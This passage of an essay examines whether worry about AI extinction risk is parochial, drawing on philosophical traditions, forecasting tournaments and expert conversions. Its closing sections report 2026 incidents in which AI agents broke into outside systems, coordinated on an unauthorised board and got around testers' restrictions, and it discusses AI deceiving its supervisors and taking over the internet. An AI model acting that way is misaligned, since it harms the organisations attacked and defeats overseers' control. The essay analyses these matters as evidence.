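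Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks who "us" refers to when people say that AI may kill us all, and why it couldn't include superintelligent AI systems. The subculture's values can weaken the objection to AI replacing humans, contrary to what critics usually suggest. Some transhumanists would regard digital minds as humanity's descendants, so they might not count the replacement of biological humans as extinction. Someone outside the subculture who counts only biological humans as "us" has more reason to object.

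### The deaths of people now alive

Critics most often say that giving priority to preventing extinction depends on longtermism. Gebru told Truthdig that more than a decade ago, someone who had attended an effective altruism conference told her that even a minute chance of a superintelligence wanting to wipe us out made it the most important thing to prevent, because so many people could live in the future. This version of the argument does depend on longtermism. Longtermists have estimated that 10^45 people a century could live in our galaxy, mostly inside computer simulations, and with numbers that large, almost any probability of extinction is enough to give preventing it priority.

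The best reply comes from Torres, a critic of longtermism who doubts that AI will kill everyone. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) starts from a claim that nearly everybody accepts, that extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it made people suffer or die early against their will. On "equivalence views", which Torres holds, nothing else about extinction is bad. On "further-loss views", extinction is also bad because it would prevent things such as future happiness or the completion of science.

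These views differ about a case in which everyone peacefully decides not to have children. The philosopher Jan Narveson saw nothing wrong with that, whereas the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought it would be the greatest conceivable crime. On both views, it would be wrong for an AI to kill everybody. Most philosophers who think it would be better if humanity no longer existed agree, because they object to killing people to bring that about.

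Many lives are at stake even without counting future generations. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the probability of extinction by one in 13,000 would save roughly as many lives in expectation as preventing a year of malaria deaths. Cutting it by one in a billion would save only eight. People who think the danger is real but minute therefore have to count future generations to justify giving it priority, but people who accept something like the researchers' median of 5 per cent do not.

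Loi and colleagues would also object to this arithmetic because it multiplies lives by a probability nobody can check. But a Kantian can reach a similar conclusion without this calculation. On this view, a company wrongs everyone on Earth if it exposes them to a serious risk of death without their consent, much as a factory wrongs its neighbours by storing explosives beside their homes.

Without longtermism, though, preventing extinction no longer automatically outranks everything else. Loi and colleagues complain that longtermists use a framework designed to override concern about present harms. Someone who counts only people alive today has to weigh a risk from AI against malaria, war and hunger.

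The reply also depends on timing. If AI caused extinction in 2150, almost nobody alive today would be killed, so caring about it requires some concern for future people. The concern most people have for their great-grandchildren would be enough.

### Buddhist, Confucian and African responses

Writers who draw on Buddhism mostly accept the danger but propose a different remedy. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes keeping increasingly independent systems aligned with human values as an existential challenge. It proposes building mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care into how an AI understands the world, rather than imposing rules from above. Emptiness here means roughly that nothing has a fixed, independent nature, and non-duality that self and other are not ultimately separate. On this view, an AI that understood this interdependence would naturally care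 about everyone's well-being.

The word "naturally" conflicts with Bostrom's thesis about intelligence and goals, because a machine might know that everything is connected and not care. *Reconsidering Intelligence* (Cheng, 2026) distinguishes artificial and human intelligence from *prajñā*, the Buddhist term for wisdom. If a system can be intelligent without having *prajñā*, Buddhists have a reason from their own tradition to fear it.

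Even a wise machine might be hard to correct. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained models on different sets of principles, one describing a virtuous agent and another describing an agent subordinate to human authority. Their results suggest a trade-off, since training for subordination reduced behaviour that would be dangerous in a super-powerful AI but made it easier for users to persuade the model to do ordinary kinds of harm.

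Song writes in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism help explain why some Chinese philosophers are less alarmed about AI than their Western counterparts. None of the three traditions places humanity above the rest of the universe, so something more intelligent than people may seem less of an affront. Many of these philosophers also doubt that machines will surpass people, which amounts to rejecting the argument's first premise. Others are more worried, including Zhao Tingyang, who considers AI a possible threat to human existence, although he thinks present systems lack subjectivity.

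Humility about humanity's place in the universe doesn't make mass death acceptable. The Confucian philosopher Mencius held that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm. Confucians traditionally think that people owe more to their families than to strangers, so they have little reason to let trillions of hypothetical people outweigh everyone alive. Extinction would also end every family line and leave nobody to honour the ancestors, which gives Confucians a reason to fear it that people in Silicon Valley rarely mention.

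*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), from Chinese scientist Zeng Yi's research group, accepts that superintelligence could exceed effective human supervision and might deceive its supervisors. Its proposal combines outside oversight with values that humans and AI would shape together. Many Western safety researchers would worry about letting the system help shape the values used to judge it, but that is a disagreement about how to respond to the danger.

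The theologian Kassa comes closer to opposing the concern itself. In *Ancient Wisdom, African Philosophy, and Future Technology* (2025), he uses ubuntu and ancient Egyptian cosmology to argue that a moratorium on AI would be misguided, because humans and technology have always depended on each other. For example, early humans might have died out without sharp stones. He says Hinton's fear may be legitimate but comes from seeing technology as a mere instrument. Yet he also writes that technological systems often gain a momentum that overrides what people intended, which is most of what the premise about escaping correction requires. The example of stone tools is also weak evidence about a technology that could act without people.

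Other African writers put different dangers first. *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence* says AI threatens communal relationships and human dignity. In their African agenda, Segun and colleagues include existential risks in their definition of AI safety and call the risks of frontier AI universal, though unequally distributed. But under a heading that mentions "loss of control", they discuss military drones, private contractors and armed groups that might seize AI-enabled weapons. They don't reject the argument for extinction risk.

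Most of these authors had read the Western literature, and several cite Bostrom, so they did not reach their agreement independently. Their agreement still shows that people can accept the factual premises without becoming utilitarians or longtermists. A few authors also cannot speak for whole traditions. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) notes that scholars often present ubuntu as a way to "correct" Western thought, and Kassa and Mhlambi use ubuntu for quite different purposes.

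### Same probability, different priorities

African governments say much more about the opportunities of AI than about its dangers. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches and statements from ten African countries and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union. They rated the emphasis on development as high in all 13 national strategies, and the attention to safety as low in six. When governments discussed safety, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias and jobs. They paid little attention to the risks of increasingly capable frontier systems, although Morocco emphasised these risks more than any other country.

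Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said "Our slumber worries me more than AI". He ranked two worries without saying how likely either disaster is, so his remark doesn't show that only rich countries believe in the danger. How much priority a risk deserves depends on how likely it is, how bad it would be, what a government can do about it and what else the money could buy.

Suppose two governments both accept a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause extinction. One regulates the leading AI companies, while the other has none to regulate, so its spending on AI safety does a thousandth as much good. Each has $100 million, and insecticide-treated bed nets save one life for every $5,000. With invented figures for the effect on AI risk, the choice looks like this:

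| | Government with leading AI companies | Government without them |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction it accepts | 5% | 5% |
| Reduction in that probability for $100 million | 0.01 percentage points | 0.00001 percentage points |
| Lives saved in expectation by AI safety | 800,000 | 800 |
| Lives saved by bed nets | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The first government should spend the money on AI safety and the second on bed nets, even though they agree about the danger and value every life equally. If the second also thinks it owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners, it has even more reason to choose bed nets. According to figures that Iluobe and Selvan cite, Africa accounts for less than 0.5 per cent of the world's production of machine learning and large language models, so most African governments are much closer to the second government's position.

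Iluobe and Selvan, who thank participants at a 2026 effective altruism conference for inspiring some of their thinking, accept only part of this defence. They reply that many of AI's harms have already reached Africa, that countries may struggle to avoid technology and rules designed elsewhere, and that large technology companies influence which risks governments notice. Governments could also join international negotiations at little cost. These are good reasons to think some governments give AI safety too low a priority, but they are not evidence about the probability of extinction.

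A government that thought this probability was 5 per cent could publish the same development strategy as one that thought it was zero. The strategy is therefore almost no evidence of what either government believes, and even weaker evidence of whether a 5 per cent estimate is parochial. The premise that the risk deserves priority now is incomplete unless it specifies who should prioritise it. It is much easier to defend for the US and Chinese governments and the AI companies than for the Zambian government.

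A low ranking is informative when the people who made it also give a probability estimate. CAICT, the Chinese think tank, gave loss of control medium-low priority partly because it thought the danger was unlikely to arise soon. Someone who expects it within five years disagrees with CAICT about a fact, and they could settle that without first agreeing on how to value the far future.

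## Whether the concern changes with evidence

New evidence should at least narrow disagreement about how soon AI could escape human control. If concern responds to evidence, both outsiders and members of the subculture should worry less after reassuring results and more after alarming ones.

### Hinton, Bengio and the colleagues they did not persuade

Until early 2023 Geoffrey Hinton thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. That May he left Google so he could speak freely about the danger. He had changed his mind for technical reasons. He had been trying to design computers that work more like brains, and he came to think that existing ones might already learn in a better way than brains do. A thousand copies of a model can each train on different material and then pool everything they learn, whereas people have to pass on knowledge slowly in words. Language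 models also contained far more knowledge than any one person, with far fewer connections than a human brain.

Yoshua Bengio had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he came to think it could arrive within 20 years, possibly within five. He had already read *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book about the danger from AI, without changing course. He later wrote that he had found it hard to accept that his own work might do harm.

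By the likelihood-ratio test, Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind are better evidence than another warning from Yudkowsky. He was already warning about AI when it could barely recognise a cat in a photograph, so his current warnings are weak evidence about today's systems. Hinton and Bengio had built their reputations on neural networks and watched them improve rapidly for a decade without calling for a halt. They also had more to lose than most people from concluding that the technology was dangerous.

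But they were already familiar with the argument. Hinton met Bostrom at a London conference in 2015 and told him that he expected no human-level AI before 2070. He and Bengio seem to have known the subculture's ideas for years and set them aside mainly because the danger looked remote. In 2023 they revised their estimates of what AI could do and how soon. ChatGPT gave them much less evidence about whether a more capable system would resist correction.

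Bengio was an outsider when he became concerned, but his later warnings don't count as further outside evidence. He has since founded a non-profit, LawZero, with money from the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, which puts him inside the network. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because of research on AI systems without goals of their own. A belief that responds to evidence should change in this way, although the research came from his own laboratory.

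Other prominent researchers saw the same systems and stayed sceptical, so counting only the converts would be misleading. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio for the same line of research. He argued that models trained on text understand the physical world less well than a house cat and cannot plan. He also thinks the urge to dominate comes from our evolution as a social species, and intelligence alone does not produce it.

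Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that a machine could outwit humanity yet lack the common sense to understand what people meant by an instruction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that an AI system's power depends on what people let it control, and that organisations hand over control slowly enough to add safeguards.

The median probability that AI researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent both before and after ChatGPT, so the wider field did not follow Hinton and Bengio in becoming more worried. Their conversions are good evidence that the concern can spread to well-informed people outside the subculture, but they don't show that most such people become worried once they see what AI can do.

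### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave outsiders much more time to consider the arguments. It ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars, and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams, eventually with members of the other group. They could win money for persuasive explanations and for correctly guessing what others would predict, because no one could be paid for correctly predicting extinction.

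Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 and 0.38 per cent. Experts also rated the other dangers higher than superforecasters did, but the gap was widest for AI.

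One possible reason is that 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts' higher figure could reflect their community as well as their knowledge. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise in his part of the tournament. He also admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people could regard recent AI progress as hype, and he was not ready to argue with such people when he met them.

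Four months of discussion barely changed either group's estimates. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They think participants more likely looked for support for what they already believed, especially about events too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the far future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was, as one would expect of people who mostly talk to those who agree with them.

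There is also some reason to doubt the sceptics' very low estimates. When the organisers asked members of the public about human extinction, the median answer was 5 per cent in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another, which used different examples and asked for odds. Superforecasters are more careful than the public, but they have practised almost entirely on questions that resolve within a year or two, and seldom on events with a probability far below 1 per cent.

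Scott Alexander, the rationalist blogger who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent. Learning from the tournament that well-chosen outsiders disagreed persuaded him to lower it to between 20 and 25 per cent, which he described as the lowest number his intuition would accept. His belief was therefore not fixed, but his estimate stayed far above both groups' medians, partly because he thought little of the sceptics' arguments.

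### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worried experts

Critics of the tournament suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for concern. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought together 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and that all 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. They looked for worried participants first through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then through the wider effective altruism community. The comparison was therefore largely between people in or near that community and people outside it.

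The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried participants a median of 31. They read background material, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. Surveys at the end showed that both groups could state the other side's best arguments well. Yet the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose only from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

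Misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. The two groups also did not disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, since both gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everybody is very difficult. The worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been disastrous for others, as the arrival of humans was for large mammals on most continents. They expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

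The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. A reader commenting on Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought this counted against them, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and one that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably weak. The reader added that people who work on AI safety have a personal stake in being right, since it would make them some of the most important people in history. Another reader replied that anyone predicting an unprecedented event has to rely on theory. Both readers make fair points. The sceptics' reliance on precedent is also a habit of thought, and it works well in most years but fails when something new happens.

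*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests another way to understand the gap. Suppose you know that a six-sided die has a star on one side, and that three other sides may each have one. You could reasonably answer one in six if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, and four in six if asked whether one could. The sceptics' estimates may have been closer to the danger they thought had been demonstrated, and the worried participants' estimates closer to the danger nobody had ruled out. If so, 0.12 and 20 per cent exaggerate how differently the two groups saw the evidence.

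The two groups were closer on other questions. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried participants 40 per cent, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. Several sceptics said they were worried about AI themselves, and one thought policy should be the same whether the chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying was 1 per cent or 25 per cent. Superforecasters in the earlier tournament had also given AI the largest share of an imaginary extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk. People who think extinction by 2100 is unlikely can therefore still think the danger deserves priority.

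Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, although OpenAI had just released GPT-4, which alarmed many other people. These participants did not treat every development as a reason for more fear. Three of the six, including one whose estimate fell from 60 to 30 per cent, explained that politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected. By that reasoning, these three should have become more worried when later summit declarations no longer mentioned loss of control.

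Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was a finding by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, or a similar group that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the worried group would become less worried if years passed without it. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning whether it had happened would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two groups on average.

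Part of the reason is that someone's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to have later, weighted by how likely each one is. A person at 0.1 per cent therefore cannot think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that some event will raise them to 1 per cent. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, gave an example in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. One event would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1 to about 1 per cent, but they gave it only about a 1 per cent chance of happening.

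Both groups also considered it informative whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important news. Still, it means superforecasters depend on their peers, as effective altruists do.

### How the forecasts have fared

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the tournament's first results, comparing predictions for 38 short-term questions with what happened. Both groups underestimated AI, and the four AI results below surprised the superforecasters more than the other group.

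| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the experts gave these outcomes a probability 2.5 times as high as the superforecasters did. AI reached the Olympiad standard in July 2025, about ten years before the superforecasters' median date and five years before the experts'. The sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly made their forecasts less accurate here. But all four outcomes reflect the same burst of progress, so the sceptics' errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

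The same assumption worked better for green technology, where both groups were too optimistic but the superforecasters were less so. In 2024, machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the most accurate individuals were no more or less worried about existential risk than the others.

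The worried side's better record on AI progress is therefore a reason to trust it more about how fast AI will improve, but a much weaker reason to trust its estimates of extinction risk. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that human-level AI would exist by 2070, their median probability of extinction from AI rose only to 1 per cent. Most of their doubt was about what such machines would do, and mathematics tests cannot resolve that.

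### A public lecture at Harvard

A March 2026 study of a Harvard audience shows that a single evening can move people much further than two months of debate. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes. Then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

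Soares and Kestin wrote up the results themselves in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median probability given to extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine became more worried and none less. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two became less worried and none more.

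This audience was unusually concerned about AI even before the talk. Ninety-three per cent already agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

The study is good evidence that the argument can persuade interested newcomers, but poor evidence that their concern tracks the risk, because nothing about AI changed during the evening. The audience heard one persuasive advocate and answered the same questions again, perhaps guessing what he hoped they would say. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, after little more than an hour. A fairer experiment would randomly assign half of the audience to hear LeCun or Mitchell instead. If people became more worried after Soares and less worried after Mitchell, the results would mainly measure the speakers'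 persuasiveness.

### The break-ins of 2026

Sceptics in the forecasting project had asked for real-world demonstrations rather than theory, and they got some in the summer of 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents carried it out over several days, coordinating on an unauthorised message board.

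There were other cases. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Anthropic disclosed within days that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in August. The same month, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around its British testers' restrictions.

METR belongs to the network of organisations that critics call a subculture, and its investigators included a contractor for another AI safety group. But the basic facts don't depend on METR, because OpenAI itself disclosed the intrusion and called it a "significant security incident". A company has little reason to invent such an incident involving its own product. In the Chinese case, the developers were in Beijing and the testers worked for the British government, so it is harder to blame such behaviour on the culture of a few Californian laboratories,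 although developers everywhere train their models in similar ways and study one another's methods.

These events support part of the argument for concern, namely that AI systems may pursue goals nobody intended and may get past barriers to do so. They also weaken LeCun's claim that systems built on language models cannot plan. He may still be right that machines have no natural urge to dominate, but the agents did not need one to break into someone else's computers.

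People lost control of the agents for a time. They did not direct the agents to attack Hugging Face and failed to stop them for days, but they then found out what had happened, investigated it and published the results. Whether the events count as loss of control therefore depends on whether the term includes temporary loss. ABC News notes that people had switched off some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. This makes the incidents less alarming as a sign of what models do under normal conditions, but more alarming to anyone who expects competing companies to be careless.

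The break-ins provide almost no direct evidence about extinction. An agent that can steal data is still far from being able to kill people in every country, and the sceptics' main objections were that killing everyone is hard and that many things would have to go wrong in succession. One of those things has now become more plausible. Someone who raises the probability of that step from 10 to 40 per cent should multiply their whole estimate by four if nothing else changes. A sceptic's estimate of 0.12 per cent would then rise to about 0.5 per cent, still far below the worried participants' 20 per cent.

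People who expect engineers to make AI safe by trial and error could also have predicted accidents like these. The two views differ more about what happens next. If LeCun is right, break-ins should become rarer and less serious as developers fix the causes, even as models become more capable. If Bengio was right to be alarmed, more capable models should keep getting past the fixes in new ways and become better at hiding it. A few years of honest incident reports from companies and governments would be better evidence than any of the forecasts made so far. New estimates from the 22 participants from 2023 would also help, since many of them said in advance what kind of event would change their estimates.

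### The warnings of September 2026

Within weeks of the break-ins, several people who had built AI issued public warnings. One was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic. A second former safety researcher from the company complained that existential threats were getting too little attention. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ex-Google DeepMind Researcher Adds to Warnings That AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’* (2026) reports that a former employee of Google's AI laboratory then said that time to prevent AI from killing all humans could be running out.

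In the most prominent warning, an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. He argued that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei wanted the United States to refuse to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

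These are the people the parochialism charge describes. Most of them come from a few companies in or near San Francisco with many ties to effective altruism. Amodei was writing about the dangers of AI a decade earlier, so his continued worry is weak evidence that the danger has grown. His call for a slowdown is more informative, because he had argued for years that careful companies should stay at the frontier. A slowdown would also cost Anthropic sales as it prepared its share offering. But the essay's restrictions on China would hurt some of Anthropic's competitors, so the essay did not go entirely against the company's interests.

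The loudest dissent also came largely from Silicon Valley, so anyone following the argument in September would have heard mostly Californians on both sides. David Sacks, who had called the proposal regulatory capture, is a Silicon Valley investor. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and argued that the way to make AI safe was to develop it in the open. Huang's company earns more when AI companies build faster, so he has at least as strong a motive to play down the danger as Amodei has to exaggerate it.

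Unlike most outsiders, the resigning researchers may have seen unreleased models. If what they saw alarmed them, their location is a side effect of where companies build the most advanced AI, much as the first people to notice a leak at a chemical plant usually work there. If they were already alarmed when they took the job, the resignations are weaker evidence. Giving the same access to sceptical academics and to government testers from several countries, and publishing each group's views before and after, would help separate these explanations.

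Amodei's forecast offers a rarer chance to test whether concern changes with evidence, because it comes with dates. He predicted that AI agents would take over the internet between March and September 2027 if companies did not take more care. A takeover would be hard to miss. If none happens, he can say that companies took more care, but readers can check whether they did slow down and add safeguards. If companies carried on as before and the agents still caused no great harm, he should become less worried.
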